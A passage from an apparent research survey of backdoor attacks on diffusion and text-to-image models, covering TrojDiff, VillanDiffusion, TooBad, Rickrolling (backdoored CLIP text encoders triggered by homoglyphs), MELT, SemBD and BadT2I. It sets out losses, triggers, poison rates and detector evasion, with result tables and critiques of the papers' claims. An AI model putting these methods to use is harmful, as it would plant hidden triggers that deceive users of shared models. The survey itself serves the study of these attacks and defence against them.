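TrojDiff's sampler replaces every ε_θ in the standard sampler with γ · ε_θ + μ. The change is needed because the network predicts only ε, while the noise and trigger mixed into the target add up to γε + μ. At each step, the sampler subtracts both to estimate the target, then adds the right amount of both back for the next step.

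Suppose a user starts from triggered noise but runs the standard sampler. Even if the network predicts ε perfectly, the estimated image is

x̂_0 = x_0 + (1 − γ) · √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) · (δ − ε)

With γ = 0.6 and the usual linear schedule, the factor in front of (δ − ε) is about 63 at step 1,000. The sampler would leave too much of the trigger in x_{t−1}, and the network would then receive inputs unlike those used in training. TrojDiff's attacker therefore has to control both the starting noise and the sampling code. Someone running a generation service could do that, but publishing the weights alone would not be enough.

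### What TrojDiff achieved

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels. They generated 50,000 images without the trigger and 10,000 with it, using either the full DDPM sampler or deterministic DDIM with 100 steps. The table gives averages over the two triggers. The clean FID comes from a model fine-tuned in the same way but without a backdoor, which makes the comparison fairer than BadDiffusion's.

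| Dataset and sampler | Known class: ASR | Unknown class: ASR | One image: MSE | Clean FID | Backdoored FID (known / unknown / one image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 84.70% | 99.55% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.60 | 4.72 / 4.80 / 4.61 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 84.40% | 98.15% | 4.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.25 | 4.37 / 4.82 / 4.39 |
| CelebA, DDPM | 94.65% | 99.45% | 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.88 | 5.65 / 5.55 / 5.80 |
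| CelebA, DDIM | 93.20% | 98.85% | 3.51 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.29 | 6.08 / 6.28 / 6.40 |

The backdoors barely changed the FID. The largest average increase was 0.57, for the digit on CIFAR-10 with DDIM, and on CelebA most of the backdoored models scored slightly better than the clean one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a whole class takes up more of the network's capacity than a single image does, which fits the CIFAR-10 figures but not the CelebA ones.

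The classifier that judged the outputs recognised only 90.00% of real test photographs of horses. The blended trigger with DDPM reached a success rate of 90.10%, so the classifier recognised those horses about as often as real ones, while the patch reached 79.30%. For the digit, TrojDiff reports in its introduction that the success rate is always above 98%, but that is true only of the averages, since the blended trigger with DDIM reached 97.60% on CIFAR-10.

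Chen and colleagues also measured *attack precision*, the share of outputs that fall within the distribution of the target class. The best result for a known class came from the blended trigger on CelebA with DDPM, with a precision of 84.70% and an ASR of 96.90%. Real test images scored lower on both, at 71.92% and 89.62%. They conclude that the outputs were closer to the training data than the test images were. A lack of variety could also explain the high precision, since a generator that produced only very typical faces would score well too. A measure of variety would show whether this happened, but the results include one only for images generated without the trigger.

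With DDIM on CIFAR-10, the success rate for the digit target, meaning the share of outputs the classifier accepted as an 8, was 98.15%. Precision was 64.95%, compared with 77.00% for real test digits. Many of the outputs were evidently recognisable but somewhat unlike real handwriting.

Training length mattered, as it had for BadDiffusion. For horses with the blended trigger and DDIM, the backdoor's success rate was 0% after 20,000 steps and 85.9% after 50,000, and rose only slightly after that.

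### How strong the trigger should be

Chen and colleagues varied γ to see how much noise the trigger can replace. At γ = 0.9, the cartoon made up only a tenth of the starting point. The success rate for horses fell to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM, presumably because the network could not reliably distinguish triggered noise from clean noise. At γ = 0.3, the trigger remained visible in some of the finished images.

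Setting γ to 0 inside the patch's square, which made it pure white with no noise, harmed the attack much more. Precision for the digit target on CIFAR-10 with DDPM fell from 75.30% to 40.10%, the MSE for the single-image target rose from 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.43 × 10⁻³, and a grey square appeared in the corner of the outputs. Chen and colleagues reason that a model can't turn fixed pixels into varied ones.

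The sampler's formula multiplies the network's prediction by γ, so the network has no influence on pixels where γ is 0. In those pixels x_T = μ, and the estimated image is μ · (1 − √(1 − ᾱ_T))/√ᾱ_T, which is about 0.003. It keeps that value at every later step, which gives mid-grey on a scale from −1 to 1.

### VillanDiffusion's three schedules

VillanDiffusion goes back to the BadDiffusion scenario, in which the attacker hands over the weights and the user picks the sampler. Chou and colleagues also wanted one attack for several families of diffusion model, so they wrote the noising process with general coefficients:

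x'_t = α̂(t) · x'_0 + ρ̂(t) · r + β̂(t) · ε

As before, x'_0 is the target and r is a training image with the trigger pasted on it. The *content schedule* α̂ sets how much of the target remains, the *noise schedule* β̂ sets the strength of the noise, and the *correction schedule* ρ̂ sets how much of r is present. The attacker copies α̂ and β̂ from the model under attack and chooses only ρ̂, which has to be about 0 at the start, where x' is the target, and about 1 at the end. Setting α̂ = √ᾱ_t, β̂ = √(1 − ᾱ_t) and ρ̂ = 1 − √ᾱ_t gives BadDiffusion. TrojDiff doesn't quite fit this form, because it also weakens the noise in poisoned samples.

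Score-based models, such as the noise conditional score network (NCSN), have different schedules. They keep α̂ constant, so the image never fades, and increase β̂ until the noise drowns it. Chou and colleagues therefore need the single step for arbitrary schedules:

x'_t = a_t · x'_{t−1} + h_t · r + w_t · ε

a_t = α̂(t)/α̂(t−1),  h_t = ρ̂(t) − a_t · ρ̂(t−1),  w_t² = β̂(t)² − a_t² · β̂(t−1)²

Reversing this step in the same way as for DDPM gives what the network has to predict for a triggered input. The required prediction also depends on the sampler.

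### Why BadDiffusion fails on deterministic samplers

In continuous time, with β now standing for the rate at which DDPM adds noise, the two kinds of sampler follow these equations backwards from noise to image:

SDE: dx = [ −½βx − β · s ] dt + √β · dw

ODE: dx = [ −½βx − ½β · s ] dt

The score s is the gradient of the log-density, w is the source of fresh random noise, and the network gives the score as s = −ε_θ/√(1 − ᾱ_t). Both equations give the same distribution of images at every time t. The score term is twice as large in the SDE as in the ODE, but the SDE also adds noise, which offsets the difference. The ODE adds no noise.

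Poisoned samples go through an ordinary diffusion whose origin has moved from 0 to r. The term −½βx therefore becomes −½β(x − r), which leaves an extra ½βr that neither standard sampler contains. The network has to supply it by predicting ε + d · r for some number d. Matching the terms in r gives

SDE: β/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · d = ½β,  so d = ½ · √(1 − ᾱ_t)

ODE: ½β/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · d = ½β,  so d = √(1 − ᾱ_t)

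The missing term is the same size for the SDE and ODE samplers, but the deterministic ODE sampler gives the network's output half the weight, so the offset has to double. BadDiffusion's k_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(1 + √α_t) is almost exactly the SDE value, because α_t is close to 1. At step 500 of the usual schedule, its network adds 0.48r to the noise estimate, while the ODE sampler would need 0.96r.

The error grows quickly. If a BadDiffusion network kept adding its usual half under an ODE sampler, the weight of r in x' would rise from 1 at step 1,000 to about 1.8 at step 900, although it never exceeded 1 in training.

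Chou and colleagues put both cases into one loss with a switch ζ, which is 1 for an SDE sampler and 0 for an ODE sampler:

‖ ε − 2H(t)/((1 + ζ)G(t)²) · r − ε_θ(x'_t, t) ‖²

H and G are long expressions in the schedules. When they are written out, most of the terms cancel, and the network's prediction for a triggered input should be

ε + 2/(1 + ζ) · h_t · β̂(t)/w_t² · r

For BadDiffusion's schedules, h_t · β̂(t)/w_t² equals k_t. The factor 2/(1 + ζ) is 1 for the SDE and 2 for the ODE, which is the doubling derived above.

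Chou and colleagues tested this by varying η, the DDIM setting that ranges from 0 for a deterministic sampler to 1 for one about as random as DDPM's. As they lowered η, the error of BadDiffusion's triggered outputs rose, while the error of a VillanDiffusion model trained with ζ = 0 fell. One sentence in the paper's main text reverses the BadDiffusion result, but the appendix and the equations support the result given here.

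The experiment also shows that the backdoor gets weaker if the user picks a more random sampler than the attacker expected. VillanDiffusion can target either kind of sampler, but the attacker fixes ζ during training, before the user chooses the sampler.

### Results across samplers

For the main experiments, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the same CIFAR-10 checkpoint as BadDiffusion, but for 100 epochs instead of 50. They then generated images with several fast samplers, including DDIM, PNDM, UniPC and DPM-Solver. The table shows results for the stop sign trigger and the shoe target, averaged over three runs.

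| Poison rate | UniPC: FID | MSE | DDIM: FID | MSE | PNDM: FID | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean checkpoint) | 11.15 | 0.338 | 16.39 | 0.337 | 12.14 | 0.338 |
| 5% | 9.03 | 0.0933 | 10.71 | 0.156 | 7.12 | 0.139 |
| 10% | 9.14 | 0.0131 | 10.75 | 0.0396 | 7.20 | 0.0294 |
| 20% | 8.96 | 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.68 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.17 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 9.74 | 8.83 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.86 | 2.42 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.79 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ |
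| 90% | 12.00 | 7.49 × 10⁻⁵ | 14.94 | 1.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.35 | 2.74 × 10⁻⁵ |

The doubled offset works with all three samplers, which produced near copies of the shoe at a poison rate of 20%. VillanDiffusion calls 10% sufficient, which overstates the results. With the stop sign as the trigger and the shoe or one of the three simple patterns as the target, structural similarity ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 at 10% and was at least 0.94 at 20%.

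This version of the backdoor also seems harder to learn. At a 5% poison rate over 100 epochs, VillanDiffusion's models processed about 250,000 poisoned samples, as many as BadDiffusion's did at 10% over 50 epochs. BadDiffusion's stop-sign models reached similarities of 0.92 to 0.99 for these four targets, while VillanDiffusion's reached 0.06 to 0.59. The larger offset may be the cause, but the runs also differed in poison rate, and VillanDiffusion trained at half precision.

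The appendix lists ten deterministic sampler configurations, but six of them (UniPC, DEIS and four versions of DPM-Solver) have identical FIDs and errors at every poison rate for several targets. PNDM, Heun's method and LMSD match one another in the same way. Different solvers should produce slightly different images, and hence slightly different scores, so the software most likely ran the same procedure under several names. The results are safer to treat as evidence about three deterministic samplers than about ten.

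Other models were harder to attack without side effects. On CelebA-HQ, a 20% poison rate implanted the backdoor in a DDPM but raised the FID by 25% to 85%. Chou and colleagues expect longer training to reduce the damage. A latent diffusion model, which denoises images in compressed form as Stable Diffusion does, needed a 70% poison rate before the stop sign trigger produced the hat. With the glasses as the trigger and the cat as the target, its FID rose by no more than 7.2%, even at a 90% poison rate.

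Score-based models were the hardest to backdoor. Chou and colleagues trained their own NCSN on CIFAR-10, and to plant the backdoor they had to add training samples that showed the trigger alone, without a photograph behind it. When the number of added samples equaled 70% of the dataset's size, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time and the FID rose by 12.7%. The noise schedule may explain the difficulty. An NCSN adds noise without fading the image, so the final noise has to be far stronger than any picture, which makes the trigger very hard to detect at the start of sampling.

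### Why clipping no longer helped

Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 mostly disabled BadDiffusion. Against VillanDiffusion, it left most backdoors in place and spoiled ordinary images from every sampler except the original DDPM sampler.

The doubled offset explains why a backdoor could survive. If the network outputs ε + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · r, the image that the noise prediction implies is

x'_0 − (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r

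The values in VillanDiffusion's implied image stay between −2 and 2, so they are only slightly out of range. BadDiffusion's implied image, by contrast, contained about 77 times r at the start of sampling. Clipping therefore removes far less of what the backdoor needs in VillanDiffusion than in BadDiffusion.

The damage to ordinary images may come from how the test was done. VillanDiffusion describes clipping every latent (the noisy x_t) rather than the estimated finished image. If that description is accurate, clipping would be expected to degrade the images, because almost a third of the values in standard Gaussian noise lie outside −1 to 1. Clipping only the estimated image might have left ordinary generation intact, although by the reasoning above it would probably not have removed the backdoor.

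### Optimising the trigger

More recent work on noise triggers has kept VillanDiffusion's loss and looked for better triggers. UIBDiffusion (Han et al., 2025) derives its trigger with the help of image classifiers, mainly to make it hard to see. In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) derive theirs from the diffusion model itself, having noticed that models learned some triggers much faster than others under identical training. They search for a pattern that already pushes the clean model's output towards the target, so fine-tuning has less to change. They also design the trigger to evade existing detectors.

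They compared the three attacks on a CIFAR-10 DDPM, with the hat as the target, 50 epochs of fine-tuning and a sampler that adds fresh noise. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion (stop sign) | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

VillanDiffusion's column is consistent with BadDiffusion's threshold of roughly 200,000 to 250,000 poisoned samples. Training for 50 epochs reaches that threshold at a poison rate of 10% but not at 5%. With TooBad's trigger, 25,000 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate of 93%, so the number needed evidently depends heavily on the trigger.

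TooBad's advantage over VillanDiffusion mostly disappears at higher poison rates. At 10%, VillanDiffusion had the higher structural similarity, 0.986 against 0.961, although Truong and Le write that TooBad does better on every measure. TooBad's main result, more than 85% success at a poison rate of 0.5%, also depends on the target, since the success rate was 83% for a cat and 81% for a stop sign.

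TooBad's optimised trigger helped with other models too. On a latent diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, TooBad succeeded 98% of the time at a 5% poison rate, compared with 32% for VillanDiffusion. Score-based models remained difficult, but TooBad's success rate reached 69% at a 25% poison rate and 98% at a 50% poison rate. VillanDiffusion failed completely at poison rates below 50% and succeeded 72% of the time at a 70% poison rate, close to what Chou and colleagues had reported.

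To measure clean quality, Truong and Le applied all three attacks to the same five pre-trained models at poison rates from 0.2% to 5%. TooBad's models had the lowest FIDs, so it did less damage than the other two attacks. Because the comparison was between backdoored models, it does not show that TooBad did no damage.

Truong and Le argue that low poison rates make these attacks realistic, because attackers can usually alter only a small part of the training data. However, their own attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it, using VillanDiffusion's altered noising process and loss, and so can poison as much of the data as they like. For this attacker, a better trigger mainly saves time. At a 5% poison rate, TooBad's backdoor was almost fully effective after five epochs.

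## Text-to-image backdoors placed in the text encoder

In a text-to-image system, the attacker can put the trigger in the prompt instead of the starting noise, and users type or copy the prompt themselves. *Tuning Just Enough*, a 2026 study of Stable Diffusion 3, points out that people often copy prompts from untrusted sources, so an attacker can deliver the trigger that way as well as through a malicious prompt tool. A character in the prompt also reaches the model without added noise.

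The Rickrolling attack changes only the text encoder. The denoising network receives the prompt only as vectors from the encoder, so if the encoder gives "a boat on a lake" the vectors of another prompt, the network generates a picture of that other prompt.

### Training a copy against the original

Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of CLIP's text encoder. One of them, the teacher E, stays fixed. The attacker trains the other, the student Ẽ, with two losses:

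L_backdoor = (1/|X|) · Σ_{v ∈ X} d( E(y_t), Ẽ(v ⊕ t) )

L_utility = (1/|X′|) · Σ_{w ∈ X′} d( E(w), Ẽ(w) )

X and X′ are separate batches of ordinary captions, v ⊕ t is a caption with the trigger t inserted, and y_t is the prompt whose picture the attacker wants. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two vectors point in the same direction. The first loss pulls the student's vectors for a triggered caption towards the teacher's vectors for the attacker's prompt. The second keeps the student's vectors for clean captions where they were. The attacker minimises

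L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

with β = 0.1 in the main experiments. (This β has nothing to do with the noise schedule.)

Since the teacher supplies every correct answer, the attacker needs no images and none of CLIP's original training data. The standard training run had only 100 steps, each with 128 clean captions and 32 triggered ones. With 64 triggered captions per step instead of 32, training took about 100 seconds on one V100 graphics card.

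### Look-alike letters and two kinds of target

Most of the experiments use *homoglyphs* as triggers. These are characters that look the same but have different Unicode codes, such as the Latin o (U+006F), the Cyrillic o (U+043E) and the Greek o (U+03BF). The encoder receives different tokens for each. Emojis, acronyms and ordinary words also work as triggers, so a filter for non-Latin characters would catch only some of these backdoors.

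Struppek and colleagues define two attacks, which differ in what the teacher receives during training:

- In a *target prompt attack*, y_t is always the same sentence, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". The backdoor discards the user's prompt and substitutes this one.
- In a *target attribute attack*, y_t is the user's own caption, with the attribute in place of the word that contains the trigger. If the attribute is "black and white photo" and the trigger sits in the word "photo", the student learns to give "a photo of a cat" the vectors of "a black and white photo of a cat".

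Attributes can also be objects or features, such as a hat or a moustache. The attacker can put the trigger in an extra keyword at the end of the prompt to avoid losing an important word.

A target prompt attack on "A boat on a lake" goes as follows:

1. A malicious prompt tool replaces the o in "on" with a Cyrillic o. The prompt looks the same on the screen.
2. The tokeniser produces different tokens for that word.
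3. The altered encoder turns the tokens into vectors close to those of "A photo of Rick Astley dancing".
4. The denoising network receives these vectors through cross-attention at every step. Guidance strengthens whatever they describe, which is now the singer and not the boat.
5. The decoder turns the finished latent into a picture of Rick Astley.

One altered letter was usually enough. In some cases, part of the original scene remained until the researchers replaced more letters.

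### Measurements for a single backdoor

The main tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each setting in the table, Struppek and colleagues trained five encoders, each with one target prompt, and averaged the results. "Similarity to target" compares the student's vectors for triggered captions with the teacher's vectors for the target prompt, and "clean similarity" compares the two encoders on captions without a trigger. The ImageNet column gives the share of photographs that CLIP classifies correctly when it uses the altered text encoder. The last column is the CLIP score between images generated with the trigger and the target prompt. For the clean encoder, this score uses images generated directly from target prompts.

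| Setting | Similarity to target | Clean similarity | FID | ImageNet accuracy | CLIP score with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82% | 30.31 |
| β = 0 (no backdoor loss) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.11% | 15.69 |
| β = 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 17.67 | 69.28% | 18.99 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24% | 30.79 |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.85 | 69.03% | 31.54 |
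| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.75% | 32.09 |
| No utility loss | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.21% | 29.06 |

At β = 0.1, triggered images matched their target prompts about as well as images the clean model generated directly from those prompts. The FID rose by only 0.49. It rose slightly more with no backdoor loss, so the extra training probably caused the increase, not the backdoor. Without the utility loss, the attack still worked, but the encoder became almost useless for anything else.

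Using Greek, Korean or Armenian look-alikes as triggers gave nearly the same results as using the Cyrillic o. Training on captions from a different dataset also made little difference, and using more than 3,200 triggered captions brought no further improvement. The encoder's output vectors were harder to match to those of long, detailed target prompts, but the triggered images still followed these prompts.

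### What the attacker gains and loses by changing only the encoder

The attack does not modify the denoising network, so a user who compares that network with the official release will find no difference. Most systems also use a pre-trained text encoder unchanged, so the backdoor does not have to survive further training.

The altered encoder also works outside image generation. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into CLIP Retrieval, a tool that searches a large image collection for pictures matching a text, and changed nothing else. Searches for a boat on a lake, each with a different trigger character, returned pictures close to the attacker's target prompts.

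These backdoors are limited because the attacker can choose only a description, and the generator must be able to draw it. BadDiffusion could train a network to reproduce one exact picture of a cat, whereas an altered encoder can only make the generator draw some cat. If the developers successfully filtered a concept out of the generator's training data, a backdoor targeting that concept will fail. Attribute backdoors also sometimes failed on celebrities, because the generator tended to preserve their usual appearance.

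The same training can also be used as a safeguard. Struppek and colleagues used words associated with nudity as triggers and an empty text as the target, so the encoder no longer passed those words on to the image generator. Prompts that only implied nudity, such as one about taking a shower, could still produce nude images.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and its three encoders

Stable Diffusion v1.4 has one text encoder, but newer systems have several. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders, CLIP-L and the larger CLIP-G, with T5-XXL, a language model that holds about 85% of the encoder parameters. If only one encoder has a backdoor, the image model still receives clean vectors from the others, which can counteract it.

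Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, measured how many encoders an attacker has to alter. They trained each encoder separately with the Rickrolling losses, then generated images with all seven combinations that included at least one altered encoder. The trigger was again a Cyrillic o. They tested four kinds of target: a whole new prompt, a style, a replacement for a dog, and a replacement for the action "pointing". A fine-tuned classifier judged the styles and objects, and a model that answers questions about pictures judged the prompts and actions.

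The answer depended on the target:

- **Object:** altering CLIP-G alone replaced the dog in 100% of triggered prompts.
- **Style:** altering both CLIP encoders was about as effective as altering all three, at close to 100%.
- **Action:** altering both CLIP encoders succeeded 76% of the time, and adding T5-XXL did not help.
- **Whole prompt:** altering both CLIP encoders succeeded 70% of the time, and altering all three raised this to 98%.

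Replacing the whole prompt is the hardest on this count, presumably because any clean encoder still represents the user's scene. The limit on actions probably comes from the generator. Chen, Jeong and colleagues suggest that how two figures interact depends partly on the denoising process, which the encoders do not fully control.

They then asked whether an attacker has to retrain whole encoders. Their method, MELT, freezes the original weights and trains *low-rank adapters*, which are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. The table compares MELT with full training of all three encoders, which changes 5,584 million parameters.

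| Target | Encoders altered by MELT | Parameters trained by MELT | ASR, MELT | ASR, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | all three | 11.40 million (0.20%) | 99% | 97.8% |
| Object | CLIP-G | 6.32 million (0.11%) | 99% | 100% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 8.06 million (0.14%) | 100% | 100% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 8.06 million (0.14%) | 77% | 76% |

The adapters matched full training for every target. They also worked on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the attack replaced the whole prompt 98% of the time with 1.74 million trained parameters, the same rate as Rickrolling with 123 million. These rates come from small tests, with 50 captions for the prompt and style targets, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

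There is only partial evidence that MELT left ordinary images intact. The FID stayed within 0.6 of the clean model's 24.46, which is reassuring, but the CLIP score between clean images and their own prompts was only about 15, even for the untouched model. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, matching pairs scored about 30, and images unrelated to the prompt scored about 15. The MELT evaluation may have paired images with the wrong captions. Whatever the cause, scores this low can't show that the model still followed its prompts.

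### Damage to prompts without a trigger

Even a sound measurement on general captions can miss damage to prompts that mention the backdoor's target. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) trained Rickrolling attribute backdoors into Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested prompts that mentioned the target without the trigger. With a backdoor for black-and-white photographs, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" could produce a colour picture. Training the encoder to link this style to a trigger had damaged its response to ordinary requests for the style.

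For each style, they combined 20 subjects with six descriptions of the style, such as "grayscale photo" or "monochrome photo". A control group of 120 prompts had the same subjects with neutral terms like "photo" or "portrait photo". They measured how far each prompt's vectors had moved:

drift(x) = 1 − cos( f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x) )

where f is the encoder. The average drift for prompts related to the target was 9.43 times that of the controls for the black-and-white backdoor, 3.17 times for a blurry style and 1.50 times for a dog. The controls barely moved, so a large ratio does not by itself mean a large change.

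The images show the harm more clearly. Chen and Zhu generated pairs of images from the clean and backdoored models, using the same random seeds, and compared their CLIP scores. For prompts about black-and-white photographs, the score fell by as much as 0.10, about a third of its normal value, while the change for the controls stayed near zero. The difference was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). If the test used all 120 prompts in each group, the gap was slightly less than half a standard deviation, which suggests moderate damage on average, with some prompts failing badly.

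The dog backdoor caused no significant difference (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu still describe severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts, but their figures hardly support this. At the 5% quantile, the score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for the controls, and at the 1% quantile the controls did slightly worse.

Their explanation for the drift is geometric. Let Δf(x) be the change in the encoder's output for prompt x. Near a target prompt x_0, a small change of wording δ gives

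Δf(x_0 + δ) ≈ Δf(x_0) + J · δ

where the matrix J describes how quickly the damage varies with the wording. The target's own vectors may hardly move while those of its neighbours move a lot. Around the black-and-white target, small changes of wording altered the drift more than they did for the controls, and most of the variation lay along a few directions. Chen and Zhu argue that a style is a direction shared by many prompts, so bending it affects all of them, while an object like a dog takes up a more compact region. Two styles and one object are not much evidence for a general rule.

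The type of training seems to matter too. When the researchers inserted a backdoor by training only the vector of one new token and freezing the rest of the encoder, scores for black-and-white prompts stayed close to normal, so the damage probably comes from changing weights that all prompts share.

These results limit what a claim of unchanged utility can mean. If one caption in 200 asked for a black-and-white photograph and each of these lost the full 0.10, the average CLIP score over the whole set would fall by 0.0005, which nobody would notice. Struppek and colleagues' figures show that the encoder behaves normally on a random sample of captions, but not that it does so on every clean prompt. The Stable Diffusion 3 results have the same limitation because they also rest on general captions, and they do not show whether small adapters cause less drift than full training. Chen and Zhu argue,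 but did not test, that disabling the trigger would not necessarily repair the drift, because the encoder's other weights would stay as the attacker left them.

### A meaning as the trigger

A text encoder places sentences with similar meanings close together. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this property to build SemBD, a backdoor with no fixed trigger word. Its trigger is a scene with a subject, an action, an object and a setting, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Different descriptions of this scene activate the backdoor, including "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly."

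SemBD leaves the text encoder frozen and edits the cross-attention layers of the denoising network. In these layers, a matrix W_k turns the prompt's vectors into *keys*, which determine how much each token counts at each place in the image. A second matrix, W_v, turns them into *values*, the content that each token contributes. If c_tr stands for the vectors of a trigger sentence and c_ta for those of the target prompt, the attacker minimises

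α_k · ‖W_k c_tr − W_k⁰ c_ta‖² + α_v · ‖W_v c_tr − W_v⁰ c_ta‖²

where W_k⁰ and W_v⁰ are the original matrices and α_k and α_v are weights. The edited layers then respond to the trigger scene as the original layers would to the target. A second loss, with weight λ, keeps the keys and values unchanged for fragments of the trigger sentence, so that "a cat" alone does not set off the backdoor.

Training used only 11 paraphrases of the scene. The backdoor generalises to others because, if the vectors of two prompts differ by at most ε, their keys differ by at most ε · ‖W_k‖, and the same holds for the values. Paraphrases the attacker never wrote therefore end up near the ones in training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and all of them produced the target. Across five pairs of triggers and targets, the average success rate was 99.94%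 on that model and 99.63% on the larger SDXL. Part of the design also serves to evade defences that look for suspicious words or attention patterns.

A trigger of this kind has no sharp edge. Without the second loss, incomplete versions of the scene activated the backdoor 77.78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85% on SDXL. At the standard setting of λ = 0.5, the rates fell to 3.04% and 5.72%. A breakdown by missing element gives a less flattering picture:

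| Prompts | False triggers, SD 1.5 | False triggers, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Setting missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Similar scene | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A user could therefore set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker wouldn't need to tamper with the prompt to deliver the trigger, but would lose control over who sees the target and when. A Cyrillic letter in an English word is much less likely to appear by chance.

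SemBD also changed ordinary images more than Rickrolling did. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured the change with LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the clean and backdoored models' images that is 0 when they are identical. The LPIPS was 0.33 for SemBD and 0.18 for Rickrolling. FID would not have detected SemBD's change, since its FID was 23.83, slightly better than the clean model's 24.49.

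## Text-to-image backdoors placed in the denoising network

An attacker who changes the denoising network instead of the text encoder isn't limited to what a text description can specify, and can make the network reproduce one exact picture or paste a patch into the corner of every triggered image. Some of these attacks require control of a whole training run, while others require a few photographs, a second of computing or a share of the training data. BAGM, an attack published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, targets several parts of the system, including the denoising network.

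### VillanDiffusion's caption triggers

VillanDiffusion has a version for prompts as well as the one for starting noise. Chou and colleagues train the network on ordinary images with their captions, and at the same time on the target picture with the same captions plus a trigger:

L = η_c · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + η_p · ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, c′)‖²

Here x_t is the noised training image, and c holds the vectors of its caption. y_t is the noised target picture, and c′ holds the vectors of the caption with the trigger appended. Both weights, η_c and η_p, were 1. The offsets that VillanDiffusion needed for different samplers are unnecessary here because the starting noise is normal and the caption carries the trigger.

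Both halves of this loss are the ordinary text-to-image loss, so minimising it amounts to ordinary training on a dataset in which every caption appears twice, once unchanged with its own image and once with the trigger added and the target as its image. The attack is therefore a form of data poisoning. However, poisoned pairs made up half of the training data, so the attack doesn't show how well an attacker who could plant only a few samples would succeed.

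Chou and colleagues froze the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and trained low-rank adapters for 50,000 steps. They tried ten triggers on two datasets, one of celebrity portraits and one of 833 captioned Pokémon pictures. A trigger's success depended on how much it changed the caption's vectors. "Mignneko" changed them a lot and worked well in both datasets. "Anonymous" changed them a lot in the portrait captions but only a little in the Pokémon captions, where it performed badly. When a trigger barely changed the vectors, the model produced the target about as often for clean captions as for triggered ones.

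This follows from the loss. If c and c′ are identical, the network receives the same condition with ordinary images half the time and the target the other half. The best it can learn is to generate each half the time, whether or not the trigger is present. The Rickrolling attack avoids this problem by training the encoder to move the vectors of triggered captions.

### BadT2I's patches, objects and styles

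BadT2I adds a term that ties the network to its original behaviour on clean prompts. Zhai and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the clean network, ε̂, and minimise

L = λ · L_backdoor + (1 − λ) · L_reg

L_reg = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

with λ = 0.5. The regularisation term L_reg compares the two networks' noise predictions for the same noisy latent and the same clean prompt, much as Rickrolling compares two text encoders. The backdoor term depends on the target:

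- For a patch, it is ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_tr) − ε‖². The latent z_t comes from a training image with the patch pasted into it, and c_tr holds the vectors of its caption with the trigger. This is the ordinary loss on altered images.
- For an object, such as a cat in place of a dog, it is ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_dog,tr) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_cat)‖². The attacker takes pictures of cats, writes "dog" for "cat" in their captions and adds the trigger. The network learns to treat the altered caption as the clean network treats the original one.
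- For a style, it is ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_tr) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_style)‖², where c_style comes from the caption with a phrase like "black and white photo" after it.

The object backdoor used only 250 pictures of each object. Training ran for 8,000 steps of 16 samples, so the network trained on each picture about 256 times. To prevent overfitting, Zhai and colleagues trained it to match the clean network's predictions instead of learning from the pictures directly.

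The attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4 used four A100 graphics cards. The trigger was a zero-width space, a Unicode character that takes up no room on screen. The patch backdoors took 2,000 training steps, or less than two hours, and the others took 8,000 steps. The clean model's FID was 12.97.

| Target | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: smiling face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
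| Patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object: dog → cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object: motorbike → bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style: black and white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Style: watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style: oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

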